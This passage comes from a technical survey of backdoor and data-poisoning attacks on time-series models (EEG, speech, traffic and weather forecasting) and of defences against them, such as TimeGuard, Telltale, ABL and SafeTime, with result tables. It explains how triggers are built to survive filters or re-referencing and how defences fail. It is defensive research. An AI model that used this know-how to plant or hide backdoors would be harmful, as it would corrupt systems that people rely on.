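The filters fail because the trigger's shape spreads its energy over many frequencies. A pulse that repeats five times a second has energy at 5, 10, 15, 20 Hz and so on, and even the 8–30 Hz filter lets five of these frequencies through. In the flashed-image data, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with pulses of only 0.5% of the raw signal's standard deviation. Slow drift probably made up most of that raw signal. If so, the filter removed the drift and left the trigger much larger relative to the remaining signal.

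Average re-referencing, another routine step, could have stopped the attack. It subtracts the mean of all the electrodes from each one, so identical pulses on every electrode cancel out. Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid this by adding pulses to only some of the electrodes, and the attack worked about as well with 10% to 30% of them.

The same subtraction would do little against BackTime. If 30% of the traffic sensors carry a disturbance of +6, the mean across sensors rises by 1.8. Subtracting that mean leaves a disturbance of +4.2 in the attacked sensors and adds −1.8 to all the others. It also removes the rush-hour pattern that the sensors share, which is most of what a traffic model has to forecast.

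Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) test band choice more directly in *Professor X*. Their attack mixes frequencies from a real EEG recording into the poisoned samples, using one reward that favours high frequencies and another that spreads the chosen frequencies apart. They tested it with and without the spreading reward, and applied a filter that removes everything above 30 Hz.

| Task and trigger | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered |
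|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, spread | 85.7% | 89.2% | 53.5% | 46.3% |
| Emotion, not spread | 85.9% | 33.3% | 50.6% | 46.6% |
| Imagined movement, spread | 100% | 100% | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| Imagined movement, not spread | 100% | 25.0% | 29.8% | 32.2% |

Without the spreading, the filter cut the attack's success to exactly the level of guessing among three emotions or four movements. With it, the attack survived on both tasks. (On a third task, epilepsy detection, the version without spreading already failed on unfiltered data, so it says nothing about the filter.)

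The filter lowered accuracy by four to seven points on emotion recognition but did not lower it on imagined movement. This makes sense, since Meng and colleagues' standard preprocessing for imagined movement also removes everything above 30 Hz. However, the classifiers were barely better than guessing at recognising imagined movements, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Inaudible triggers in speech

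Filtering is best suited to triggers that people cannot hear. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, to attack models that recognise spoken commands. The attack reached a 100% success rate with less than 1% of the training clips poisoned. With 80 poisoned clips, a small convolutional network was 87.5% accurate on 30 commands, compared with 87.6% for a clean model.

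A recording can contain a 21 kHz tone only if it has more than 42,000 samples per second. Speech systems usually use 16,000, which cannot capture anything above 8 kHz and so already excludes the trigger. Koffas and colleagues had to convert 16 kHz recordings to 44.1 kHz before they could add the tone. The speech in their experiment therefore had no real content near the trigger's frequency, and a low-pass filter should have removed the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. They say that such a filter could defeat the attack, but they did not test one. They caution that software filters take computing time and that some applications, such as recognising musical genres, use these frequencies.

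The order of filtering and downsampling also matters. Keeping every second sample of a 44.1 kHz recording without first filtering it turns the 21 kHz tone into one of about 1 kHz, in the middle of the speech band.

Low-pass filtering a recording cannot remove some other attacks on speech models. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes an attack by Zheng and colleagues that plays ultrasonic signals to a microphone. The microphone distorts them, so the recorded trace is no longer ultrasonic. A filter in front of the microphone might stop the signal, but a digital filter applied to the recording would not. Sensor owners should therefore ask what filtering took place before the data was digitised as well as after.

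Some triggers lie in the speech band but are not speech. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording where someone is talking, can mitigate an attack on the speech recogniser Whisper that uses environmental sounds. It also describes attacks that use properties of the speech itself, such as pitch, and survive input filters. A forecasting trigger made by holding back real traffic would also survive filtering, because it consists of real traffic that the model needs to read.

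### Deciding whether a filter is worth using

A filter helps when the trigger lies in a frequency band that the task does not use. The defender can't locate the trigger but can test whether the task uses a band by training two models, one on the series as received and one on histories with that band filtered out. The targets stay unfiltered for both. If the models forecast later, unfiltered readings equally well, the task probably doesn't need the band. If so, removing it permanently doesn't reduce accuracy and prevents the attacker from using it. The comparison is less reliable if the later readings are also poisoned, because a model that has learned the poison may appear more accurate.

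If a forecaster can do without any frequency band, it will usually be the one with the fastest variation. Filtering out that band can remove an alternating trigger like the one in the example, but an attacker has little reason to use one. Obioma and colleagues gave BackTime a smooth trigger and let it alter 2 of the 21 weather channels, with events at 1% of time steps. The implanted effect was 0.954. A filter that removed such a trigger would also remove slow changes in the weather.

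## Filtering samples by how the model learns them

Anomaly scores, frequency screens and low-pass filters all work on the series before training. A defender can also train a model on the suspect data and examine how it learns each sample. A backdoor is a second task the model learns alongside its real one. The samples that teach the backdoor may cause unusual activity inside the network, or the model's error on them may fall unusually fast or fluctuate differently late in training. Researchers developed methods to detect these signs in classifiers, mostly of images, and Nguyen and colleagues found that most of these methods help very little with forecasting models.

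### Unusual internal representations

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the output from that list. Spectral signatures, a defence from 2018, searches these lists for outliers. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, explain that it relies on poisoned samples forming a separate group among the samples with the same label. It works as follows:

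1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the representation h of every sample.
2. Subtract the average representation μ of all samples with the same label.
3. Find the direction v in which the differences h − μ vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the average in that direction, ((h − μ) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose six pictures have the label "cat" and the model represents each one with two numbers. The four real cats are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two mislabelled dogs with a trigger are both at (6, 0). The average is (2, 0), and most of the variation is in the first number. The dogs score 16 and the cats score 1 or 9, so removing the two highest-scoring samples removes the poison. Removing the top three would also remove a real cat, and the defender doesn't normally know how many samples to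 remove.

The method needs labels because poisoned samples stand out only from other samples with the same label. For forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the labels with 5, 10 or 20 groups of windows that had similar representations. They did the same for TED, which tracks how close a sample stays to its nearest group member from one layer of the network to the next, and for a refinement called TED++. There is no particular reason for such groups to separate poisoned windows from clean ones the way a false label does.

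### Loss that falls too fast

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defence from 2021, assumes that a trigger is a shortcut. Learning that a small patch means "cat" is easier than learning what cats look like, so the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) should fall first on poisoned samples.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, describe the two stages. The defender first trains for a few epochs, or passes through the data, and sets aside the samples with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the dataset. The defender then trains the model to minimise

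(average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples).

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the isolated samples' labels, which is supposed to undo the link between trigger and label. The defender needs to isolate only enough poisoned samples to represent the trigger, so isolating 1% of the data can be enough even when 10% is poisoned.

The shortcut assumption does not always hold. Gao and colleagues found that when a backdoor works only on pictures from one class, such as aeroplanes, the poisoned samples often have a higher loss than the clean ones. With Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct and poisons as little as 0.05% of the data, the poisoned samples had a higher loss throughout training. In both cases, ABL would set aside mostly clean samples.

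### E2ABL on time-series classifiers

Jiang and colleagues' own method, E2ABL, combines the two stages. It adds a second output, or head, to the early layers of the network. These layers can learn a simple shortcut but not the full task, so the second head should learn the backdoor well and everything else badly. After two epochs of training the second head alone, the method scores each sample by how its loss L changed from epoch to epoch:

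Δ = Σ (L_i − L_{i−1}) / (i − 1)², with the sum running from epoch i = 2 to the latest one.

The division gives early changes the most weight. If a poisoned sample's loss goes from 2.0 to 0.5 to 0.3, its score is −1.5 − 0.2/4 = −1.55. A clean sample whose loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5 to 1.0 scores −0.5 − 0.5/4 = −0.63. The 20% of samples whose loss falls most steeply go to the second head, and the rest train the main head. The steepest 1% also get new labels based on the main head's predictions and return to that head's training data. The second head is discarded at the end.

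Jiang and colleagues tested this on spoken Arabic digits, heartbeats and hand gestures, with 10% of the samples poisoned. They used two versions of the TimeTrojan attack and the generated triggers from their earlier work. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, ABL | Success, E2ABL | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ABL | Accuracy, E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
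| TimeTrojan, gradient version | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| TimeTrojan, evolutionary version | 97.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 77.9% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Generated triggers | 96.8% | 16.8% | 13.4% | 90.4% | 85.2% | 88.5% |

Both defences worked well, and E2ABL changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points when the training data was clean. Generated triggers were the hardest to remove, probably because a trigger that differs in every sample gives the model less of a shortcut.

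These are good results for time-series data, but E2ABL would be hard to use for forecasting. It corrects false labels, and forecasting data has no labels to correct. It also assumes that less than 20% of the samples are poisoned, whereas a 3% temporal poisoning rate can put altered values into more than half of the windows. Sending a larger share of the samples to the second head would leave the main head with less data. If too few are sent, poisoned samples may reach the main head, and in Jiang and colleagues' image experiments the attack recovered noticeably when fewer than five did.

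### Telltale and the spectrum of the loss

Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it on. It does not assume that poisoned samples have a low loss. Instead, it treats the loss of each sample over the epochs as a short time series and looks for samples whose curves differ from the rest:

1. Train until the loss on held-out data levels off, then continue for a set number of epochs. Keep only the losses from this later period.
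2. Compress each sample's loss curve with a recurrent network to reduce the noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the compressed curve and record the strength and starting point of each cycle.
4. Group the samples with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of groups and can leave outliers ungrouped.

Suppose that late in training one sample's loss alternates between 0.10 and 0.02 while another's stays at 0.06. Both average 0.06, so ABL could not separate them, but only the alternating curve has energy in the fastest cycle.

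On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Telltale caught between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned pictures for four kinds of trigger and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. It caught about 97% for the backdoor limited to one class and 96% for Narcissus. On speech and text, it caught at least 94.65% of the poisoned samples.

Waiting for the loss to settle is important. When Gao and colleagues used the whole loss curve instead, detection of a simple patch trigger fell from 99.9% to 90.2%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.17% to 2.13%. Without the Fourier transform, detection was 83.3% and the false positive rate 40.1%. The transform alone can't explain this second difference, because it multiplies all distances between samples by the same factor and so can't make two groups relatively further apart. The gain must come from recording strength and starting point separately, or from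 the fixed radius of 5 that DBSCAN uses to decide which samples are close. Anyone using Telltale on other data should expect to adjust that radius.

Telltale's false positive rate is low, but it can exceed the 0.61% maximum given in Gao and colleagues' abstract. It reached 1.24% on an entirely clean CIFAR-10, where the two rival methods flagged 6.6% and 37% of the pictures. Even at 0.61%, most flags can be false when poison is rare. When the Narcissus attack poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training pictures, Telltale caught 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean ones, so only 7% of its flags were correct.

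The model misclassified many of the wrongly flagged pictures, about 59% for two of the triggers. In sensor data, the equivalent would probably be accidents, storms and other hard-to-predict periods, which a forecaster's owner may particularly want to keep.

According to Gao and colleagues, Telltale is the only method of finding poisoned training samples that also works outside classification. Their evidence is one experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs. They put a white square on 1% of 4,113 training pictures and changed their age labels to 50. Telltale found all the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged about two clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.04%.

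Age estimation and forecasting are both regression tasks, but they have little else in common. In age estimation, each picture is a separate sample with a single value to predict, and every poisoned picture has the same false value, so that value is almost a class label. In forecasting, the windows overlap, the target has many channels and time steps, and the attacker's pattern moves up and down with the local level of the series.

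### Thirteen defences on forecasting data

Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen classification defences to forecasting. Ten act before, during or after training, and the other three check live inputs. They used PEMS03, the weather data and ETTm1, a set of electricity transformer readings with only seven channels. The victim models were FEDformer, which works partly on frequencies; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and SimpleTM, which uses wavelets and self-attention. The main attacks were a fixed random trigger, BackTime and a forecasting version of FreqBack, with the usual 12-step windows and poisoning rates of 3% and 30%.

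To compare the defences, they introduced the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER). Let C₀ and P₀ be the clean error and the attack error of the undefended model, and C and P the same errors with the defence. Then

ρ_P = 1 − P₀/P and ρ_C = 1 − C₀/C,

FDER = [max(0, ρ_P) − max(0, ρ_C) + 1] / 2.

A defence that changes nothing has an FDER of 0.5, and so does one that doubles both the clean error and the attack error. Doubling the attack error alone gives 0.75. On the weather data, TED++ raised TimesNet's attack error under the random trigger from 12.7 to 32.2, but it also raised the clean error from 16.7 to 30.8, so the FDER was only 0.573.

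The table shows the scores on PEMS03, averaged over the three models, for the methods that act before or during training. TimeGuard is Nguyen and colleagues' own method.

| Method | What it relies on | Needs clean data | Random trigger | FreqBack | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | internal representations | no | 0.502 | 0.475 | 0.539 |
| TED | representations across layers | yes | 0.528 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
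| TED++ | representations across layers | yes | 0.499 | 0.473 | 0.513 |
| ABL | low early loss | no | 0.493 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | loss, with repeated splitting of the data | yes | 0.454 | 0.475 | 0.532 |
| PDB | a second backdoor that the defender controls | yes | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | similarity and loss in each channel | no | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

The three methods that filter whole windows by their representations made almost no difference. The two that rely on loss, ABL and ESTI, also made almost none, averaging 0.497 over the random trigger and BackTime. The whole-window filters did better in one case, scoring between 0.618 and 0.644 against the random trigger on the weather data. TED++'s score there came mostly from FEDformer, on which it reached 0.845, compared with 0.514 on SimpleTM.

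PDB was the best of the existing methods. The defender plants a backdoor with a known mark and a known effect, such as adding a small constant to the forecast, then puts the mark on every live input and subtracts the constant from the result. Against BackTime on PEMS03, this raised the attack error from 14.2 to 22.4 but also raised the clean error by 7.7%. PDB needs verified clean data, and Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows how long the attacker's trigger is. They found that PDB does much worse without that knowledge. It may work partly by covering up the trigger, which would explain why the length matters.

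### Why whole-window filters and loss tests fail

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these failures to two properties of forecasting data.

One is dilution, because BackTime alters 30% of the channels but a whole-window filter gives each window a single score that covers all of them. If the poison halves the loss in the altered channels, from 0.4 to 0.2, the window's average falls only to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34. The normal difference between a quiet night and a busy morning could easily hide that drop. Nguyen and colleagues measured how similar each window in the weather data was to its nearest neighbours. On this measure, poisoned windows differed sharply from clean ones in the altered channels, but not in the others.

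The gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples also closes almost immediately. When Nguyen and colleagues trained FEDformer on poisoned weather data, the loss of the poisoned windows reached the level of the clean ones within a few epochs. ABL depends on this gap, and hardly any of it is left by the time ABL isolates samples.

This is probably because clean windows are also easy to learn at first. A forecaster can reach a fairly low error by predicting that the next hour will resemble the last few readings, while an image classifier has no similarly simple rule for ordinary pictures. The poisoned windows also contain parts that no shortcut can predict. In a 12-step target with a 7-step target pattern, the last five readings are genuine and often follow a sudden jump. Windows that contain the target pattern but not the trigger also have a high loss, even though they are full of altered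 data.

Neither problem rules out Telltale. Nguyen and colleagues' finding is about the level of the loss early in training, while Telltale uses fluctuations in the loss after training has settled. Nguyen and colleagues did not include Telltale in their comparison, and Gao and colleagues did not try it on a forecaster. Dilution would probably be a problem for Telltale because it gives each sample one loss curve. Clustering with DBSCAN also relies on most samples being clean, which may not be true of heavily overlapping windows. A fair test would record a separate loss curve for each channel. On PEMS03 that would mean about 5.6 million curves, but a defender could cluster one channel at a time.

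### How TimeGuard builds its training pools

TimeGuard deals with dilution by deciding separately for each channel which windows to learn from. If a window has a suspicious target for sensor 12, the model skips that target but still learns from the other 357 sensors. The training loss is

(Σ m_{t,c} · ℓ_{t,c}) / (Σ m_{t,c}),

where ℓ_{t,c} is the forecasting error for channel c in the window at time t, and m_{t,c} is 1 if that window is in the channel's reliable pool and 0 otherwise. The model still receives the histories of all channels, including altered ones. This matters less than it might seem, because BackTime's triggers have almost no effect without the target patterns.

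No clean data is available to start the pools, so TimeGuard fills them with windows that pass two tests.

The first is a reverse-forecasting test, in which TimeGuard trains a second model for 10 epochs to reconstruct the history from the values that follow it. The attacker designed the trigger to predict the target pattern but had no reason to make the prediction work in reverse, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. In each channel, the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error pass.

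The reasoning is not entirely convincing. If the trigger is the same every time, a model can learn what comes before the target pattern just as easily as what comes after the trigger. Even BackTime's generated triggers are very similar to each other on traffic data.

The other test measures how closely each window resembles others in the same channel. TimeGuard calculates the correlation r between two windows, giving the most weight to steps near the point where the history ends and the target begins. A step k steps from the start of the target has weight exp(−k²/8), which is 1 at k = 0, 0.61 at k = 2 and 0.14 at k = 4. If a BackTime trigger ends exactly where the history does, the 11 altered steps get about 99% of the total weight, so the genuine readings around them barely affect r.

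The distance between two windows is 1 − r, where r is their correlation, and a window's score is its average distance to its K nearest neighbours, with K set to 20 or 32. For example, with K = 3, a poisoned window that correlates with its neighbours at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 scores 0.02, while a clean one with correlations of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 scores 0.15. The filter keeps the 20% of windows with the highest scores. The training part of PEMS03 can hold about 470 poisoning events at the usual rate, so each poisoned window has far more than 32 close matches. An attack with fewer events than K would be harder to separate this way.

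Only windows that pass both tests enter the initial pool. If the tests were independent, 4% of each channel's windows would pass both, or about 630 of PEMS03's 15,700 training windows. The forecaster trains on this pool for 10 epochs.

Over the next 90 epochs, the pool grows steadily from 20% to 50% of each channel. At each epoch, TimeGuard measures how far every window is from the windows currently outside the pool, where the poison should increasingly be concentrated. From the most distant windows, it admits those with the lowest loss. For example, to fill a pool of 40%, it might take the most distant 50% and drop the one-fifth of those windows with the highest loss. Selecting by low loss alone would let the poison back in, and selecting by distance alone would favour random noise. Nguyen and colleagues' plain-language summary for the ICML conference describes this step as a comparison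 with trusted examples, but the published algorithm compares windows with the untrusted ones outside the pool.

### Why poisoned windows resemble each other

The distance test would fail if an attacker could easily make every poisoned window different. Nguyen and colleagues argue that varying the windows would weaken the backdoor, and they support this with a mathematical bound.

They replace the neural network with a simpler forecaster that averages the targets of all training windows and gives more weight to windows whose histories resemble the current one. The weight of two histories u and v is exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For an input x with a trigger, let ŷ(x) be the forecast and T(x) the attacker's target. Then

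‖ŷ(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ N_b · M · ε / (N_p · exp(−γσ²)) + λ · σ

- N_p is the number of poisoned windows and N_b the number of others.
- M is the furthest that any other window's target is from the attacker's target.
- ε is the largest weight that any other window has.
- σ is the typical (root mean square) distance between x and the poisoned histories.
- λ limits how quickly the attacker's target changes as the history changes.

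The first term is the influence of the ordinary windows. Each has a weight of at most ε and can move the forecast by at most M, while the poisoned windows together have a weight of at least N_p · exp(−γσ²). The second term accounts for small differences between the poisoned windows' targets. Both terms shrink as σ gets smaller, so an attack is most likely to succeed when the poisoned histories are close to each other and to the live input.

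Suppose there are 300 poisoned windows and 9,700 others, with M = 4, ε = 0.001 and γ = λ = 1. If σ is 0.5, the forecast is within 0.17 + 0.5 = 0.67 of the attacker's target. If σ is 2, the bound is 7.1 + 2 = 9.1, which guarantees nothing because it is more than twice M.

The bound shows that similar windows are enough for a successful attack, but it does not show that they are necessary. Unlike this simple forecaster, a neural network can also learn features that very different histories share. Obioma and colleagues' attacks with varied target shapes were still strong, so similarity is better regarded as a common feature of current attacks that can be removed with some loss of strength. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised similarity in an adaptive attack, TimeGuard became less effective but still worked.

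Clean windows can also resemble each other, especially in electricity load data, where TimeGuard's distance score would be low for many of them. A test on the 321-channel electricity dataset would have been useful, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report one.

### TimeGuard's results

The table shows the average errors of the three models under BackTime. The units differ between datasets.

| Dataset | Clean error: none | Clean error: PDB | Clean error: TimeGuard | Attack error: none | Attack error: PDB | Attack error: TimeGuard |
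|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

On PEMS03, TimeGuard clearly beats PDB without needing clean data. Its attack error of 39.3 is about what Obioma and colleagues measured after repairing the training targets, which suggests that little of the backdoor is left. Tests on eight model designs, some built on language models, gave similar results. The attack error ranged from 3.2 to 22.7 without a defence and from 32.0 to 41.2 with TimeGuard.

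TimeGuard's results on ETTm1 are less impressive. Its FDER was 0.652, practically tied with PDB's 0.648. TimeGuard keeps the clean error within 5% of the undefended model's, as Nguyen and colleagues say, but only on some datasets. On ETTm1 the clean error rose by 8% to 18%, depending on the attack. ETTm1 has only seven channels, so the model may have fewer other sensors to learn from when it skips a target.

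The highest scores also need some caution. Against the random trigger on PEMS03, the attack error with TimeGuard averaged 104.7, and for some model designs it exceeded 200. A forecast that far from the attacker's target is probably also far from the true values. The trigger no longer produces the attacker's chosen values, but it still seems to disturb the forecast badly, and this raises FDER because the metric compares triggered forecasts only with the target. A defender should also measure how far triggered forecasts are from the true values.

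Nguyen and colleagues also varied the attack in other ways. When BackTime altered every channel of PEMS03, the FDER was still 0.748, although SimpleTM's attack error only rose from 5.8 to 13.9. Against a version of BadTime that writes a fixed trigger into the dataset, TimeGuard raised the average attack error from 20.9 to 38.1, about the same as PDB, but with 11% lower clean error. The defence became slightly weaker for two of the three models when the forecast was 36 or 48 steps long, but so did BackTime.

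### Which parts do the work

Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of TimeGuard one at a time and repeated the PEMS03 tests.

| Version | FDER, random trigger | FDER, BackTime | Attack error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.868 | 0.808 | 39.3 |
| One pool for whole windows | 0.478 | 0.507 | 14.9 |
| No reverse-forecasting test | 0.865 | 0.796 | 39.6 |
| No distance test for the initial pool | 0.853 | 0.795 | 38.3 |
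| Neither initial test | 0.852 | 0.799 | 38.6 |
| Pool grows by loss alone | 0.607 | 0.586 | 22.9 |

With one pool for whole windows, the defence stops working, and the attack error returns almost to the 14.2 measured with no defence. This is the best evidence that dilution is the main reason the older filters fail. Expanding the pool by loss alone also weakens the defence badly. SimpleTM stays fairly well protected, but FEDformer does not, and its attack error of 9.5 is lower than with no defence.

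The two initial tests hardly matter, since removing both worsened FDER by less than 0.02, although Nguyen and colleagues call them critical. A simpler version could reasonably leave out the reverse-forecasting model and keep the separate pools and the distance rule.

TimeGuard leaves at least half of the windows in every channel out of the pool, even in channels the attacker has not altered, so it does not identify which data is poisoned and has no detection rate or false positive rate to report. To find out which sensors an attacker altered, a defender needs a test that scores each channel, such as a search for target patterns that repeat more than the time of day would explain.

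TimeGuard adds a moderate amount of training time on ordinary datasets. On PEMS03, it took 3,372 seconds on average, 1.58 times as long as the 2,134 seconds for undefended training. PDB took 3,073 seconds and ESTI 9,054. TimeGuard's distance calculations take longer as the number of channels grows. On GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 channels, training took about six hours instead of less than two, or 3.53 times as long as without a defence. With SimpleTM on GBA, clean error also rose by 22%, and TimeGuard's FDER of 0.566 was below PDB's 0.612, although TimeGuard was still ahead on average.

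## Setting the threshold and deciding what to do with flagged data

A low detection threshold catches more poisoned samples but also flags more clean ones. Because most data is usually clean, a detector with even a small false positive rate can flag more clean samples than poisoned ones.

### Why most flags can be false

A year of five-minute readings from one sensor has 105,120 time steps. If an attacker altered 3% of them, or 3,154, and 5% of the clean steps score above the threshold, the detector flags about 5,098 clean steps, no matter how many of the altered steps it catches.

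| Share of poisoned steps caught | Poisoned steps flagged | Clean steps flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (guessing) | 158 | 5,098 | 3% |
| 8% | 252 | 5,098 | 5% |
| 86% | 2,712 | 5,098 | 35% |

The 8% is the best average result against BadTime in Xiang and colleagues' detector tests, and the 86% is one of GDN's results on their control.

If π is the share of steps that are poisoned, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

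precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For at least half of the flags to be correct, f can be at most πt/(1 − π). In this example, that limit is 2.7% for the stronger detector and 0.25% for the weaker one.

The defender doesn't know π, and its value depends on what counts as poisoned. In BackTime, 3% is the share of steps at which an event starts, but up to a third of all steps can be altered. With π at 33%, the weaker detector would be no better at finding poison, but its precision would be 44%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

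### Testing many channels

The number of false flags also grows with the number of tests. If a defender tests 358 clean traffic sensors and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, about 18 will be flagged. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag across all 358 tests below 5%, it sets each test's false positive rate at 0.05/358, or 0.014%. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this raises the cutoff from 1.64 to 3.63 standard deviations.

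SafeTime, the method that Obioma and colleagues propose, uses this kind of correction. It looks for target patterns that repeat more than the time of day explains, and relabels each channel it flags by replacing all of that channel's training targets with estimates from the unflagged channels. Its basic error rate is 0.001, which gives a cutoff of 3.1 for a single test. Testing each of 358 channels in two ways raises the cutoff to 4.7. SafeTime also compares every channel with up to 45 groups of channels, which brings the total to as many as 32,220 tests and the cutoff to 5.4. Because the cutoff grows slowly with the number of tests, the correction does little to reduce detection if the evidence in each channel is strong. It works poorly for testing single readings, because BackTime keeps each altered reading close to normal.

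The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution. SafeTime estimates the normal range of a score from 200 random comparisons with other days. Those comparisons alone can't show that a score is rarer than about 1 in 200, but the cutoff of 4.7 is supposed to represent odds of 1 in 716,000, so the method has to assume that scores follow the normal distribution that far into the tail. Obioma and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoffs do not guarantee an error rate.

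The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the channels by p-value, the chance of a clean channel scoring at least as high, and flags the first k channels if the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/358. If an attacker altered 107 channels, the procedure would flag them all if each had a p-value below about 0.015, compared with 0.00014 under Bonferroni. The procedure suits attacks on many channels, but it also needs accurate p-values.

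### False alarms on clean series

Obioma and colleagues ran SafeTime on the five datasets before any poisoning, then trained six forecasting models on the relabelled data. The last two columns compare these models' errors with those of models trained on the original data.

| Dataset | Channels flagged | Average change in error | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 2 of 358 | +0.19% | −0.70% to +1.64% |
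| PEMS04 | 0 of 307 | +0.22% | −0.28% to +1.24% |
| PEMS08 | 3 of 170 | −0.54% | −2.50% to +1.40% |
| Weather | 8 of 21 | +4.40% | −13.02% to +37.30% |
| Electricity | 3 of 321 | −0.13% | −3.11% to +2.84% |

SafeTime's tests have a combined nominal error rate of 0.3% per series, yet they produced false flags in four of the five clean series. The normal distribution evidently fits the highest scores poorly.

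On PEMS04, SafeTime flagged nothing and so changed no targets, but one model's error still rose by 1.24%. Changes of about that size are probably variation between training runs. This variation could hide real damage to individual sensors, because doubling the error for two average sensors out of 358 would raise the overall error by only 0.56%, so a defender should check the relabelled channels separately.

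The increase on weather data comes almost entirely from one model, Informer, whose error rose by 37.3%. The other five models improved by 2.2% on average. The number of flags also can't be used to tell whether the weather data is poisoned, because SafeTime flagged eight channels in the clean series and an average of eight in those poisoned by BackTime, where six of the flags were correct.

The same problem affects any decision about a whole dataset. Suppose one dataset in a hundred is poisoned, and the defender rejects every dataset with at least one flagged channel. If this rule rejects all the poisoned datasets and four-fifths of the clean ones, as in this small sample, only about 1.2% of the rejected datasets are poisoned.

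A stricter error rate doesn't necessarily reduce false flags. When Obioma and colleagues made the basic error rate ten times stricter, false flags on the clean series rose from 16 to 38. When they made it ten times looser, there were 28. The error rate also determines which moments SafeTime examines and how it groups channels, so changing it changes the tests. Doubling the number of random comparisons to 400 should have made the results more stable, but it produced 54 false flags. The count of 16 at the default settings may therefore be slightly lucky.

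### What detectors flag by mistake

Obioma and colleagues do not report which events caused their false flags, but several ordinary events look like poisoning. A storm can change many weather channels at once. Several times a year, on public holidays, the electricity load of many offices follows the same unusual curve. This curve looks suspicious when compared with the same time on other days, because most of those are working days. Weekends can cause the same problem if the method removes only the daily cycle.

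Sensor faults can also repeat. *Managing Anomalies in Energy Time Series for Automated Forecasting* (Turowski, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) models two faults, based on real meter records, in which the meter reports zeros for a while and then a large spike. In one, the spike is the total consumption the meter failed to report while it was sending zeros. A network outage could produce this pattern in many meters at once. Missing-value codes are even more regular, since the same impossible number appears every time. A defender should turn them into gaps before calculating any scores.

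Removing faults usually helps a forecaster, but removing storms and holidays can make its forecasts worse when people need them most. This may be hard to see in the average error. If 1% of the test data comes from storms and the error there rises by half, the overall error rises by only about 0.5%, or somewhat more if storms were already hard to forecast.

### The cost on poisoned series

When the training data is poisoned, a defence can lower the ordinary forecasting error, or clean error, by removing damage that the attack caused. The table shows the change in clean error relative to an undefended model trained on the same poisoned series. Nguyen's figures are changes in the average error across three models, while Obioma's are averages of the changes in six models.

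| Dataset | TimeGuard, BackTime (Nguyen) | TimeGuard, BackTime (Obioma) | TimeGuard, TDBA (Obioma) | SafeTime, BackTime (Obioma) | SafeTime, TDBA (Obioma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | +2.5% | +2.2% | +3.5% | −3.6% | −2.9% |
| PEMS04 | — | +3.0% | +3.8% | −1.3% | −1.8% |
| PEMS08 | — | +4.5% | +6.1% | −0.5% | −0.6% |
| Weather | −0.5% | +0.9% | +2.1% | −4.7% | −12.8% |
| Electricity | — | +9.2% | +15.6% | −30.2% | −1.5% |
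| ETTm1 | +13.8% | — | — | — | — |

The two papers report similar results on PEMS03 and weather data. TimeGuard does worse on average in Obioma and colleagues' tests, mostly because of the electricity data. Those tests used TimeGuard's published settings, and a defender might get better results by tuning them for that dataset.

Defences look better when compared with a poisoned model than with a clean one, though. On the electricity data, BackTime raised the average error from 369 to 611. The error was 662 with TimeGuard and 434 with SafeTime, 79% and 18% above the clean level. Even when Obioma and colleagues gave the relabelling step the exact channels and times the attacker had altered, the error was 393.

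A defence's effect on clean data is easier to see when an attack poisons few channels. In eight tests with at most 10% of the electricity channels poisoned, the undefended model's error was between 289 and 313. SafeTime left it almost unchanged, but TimeGuard raised it to between 385 and 417, plausibly because it skips at least half of the windows even in unaltered channels.

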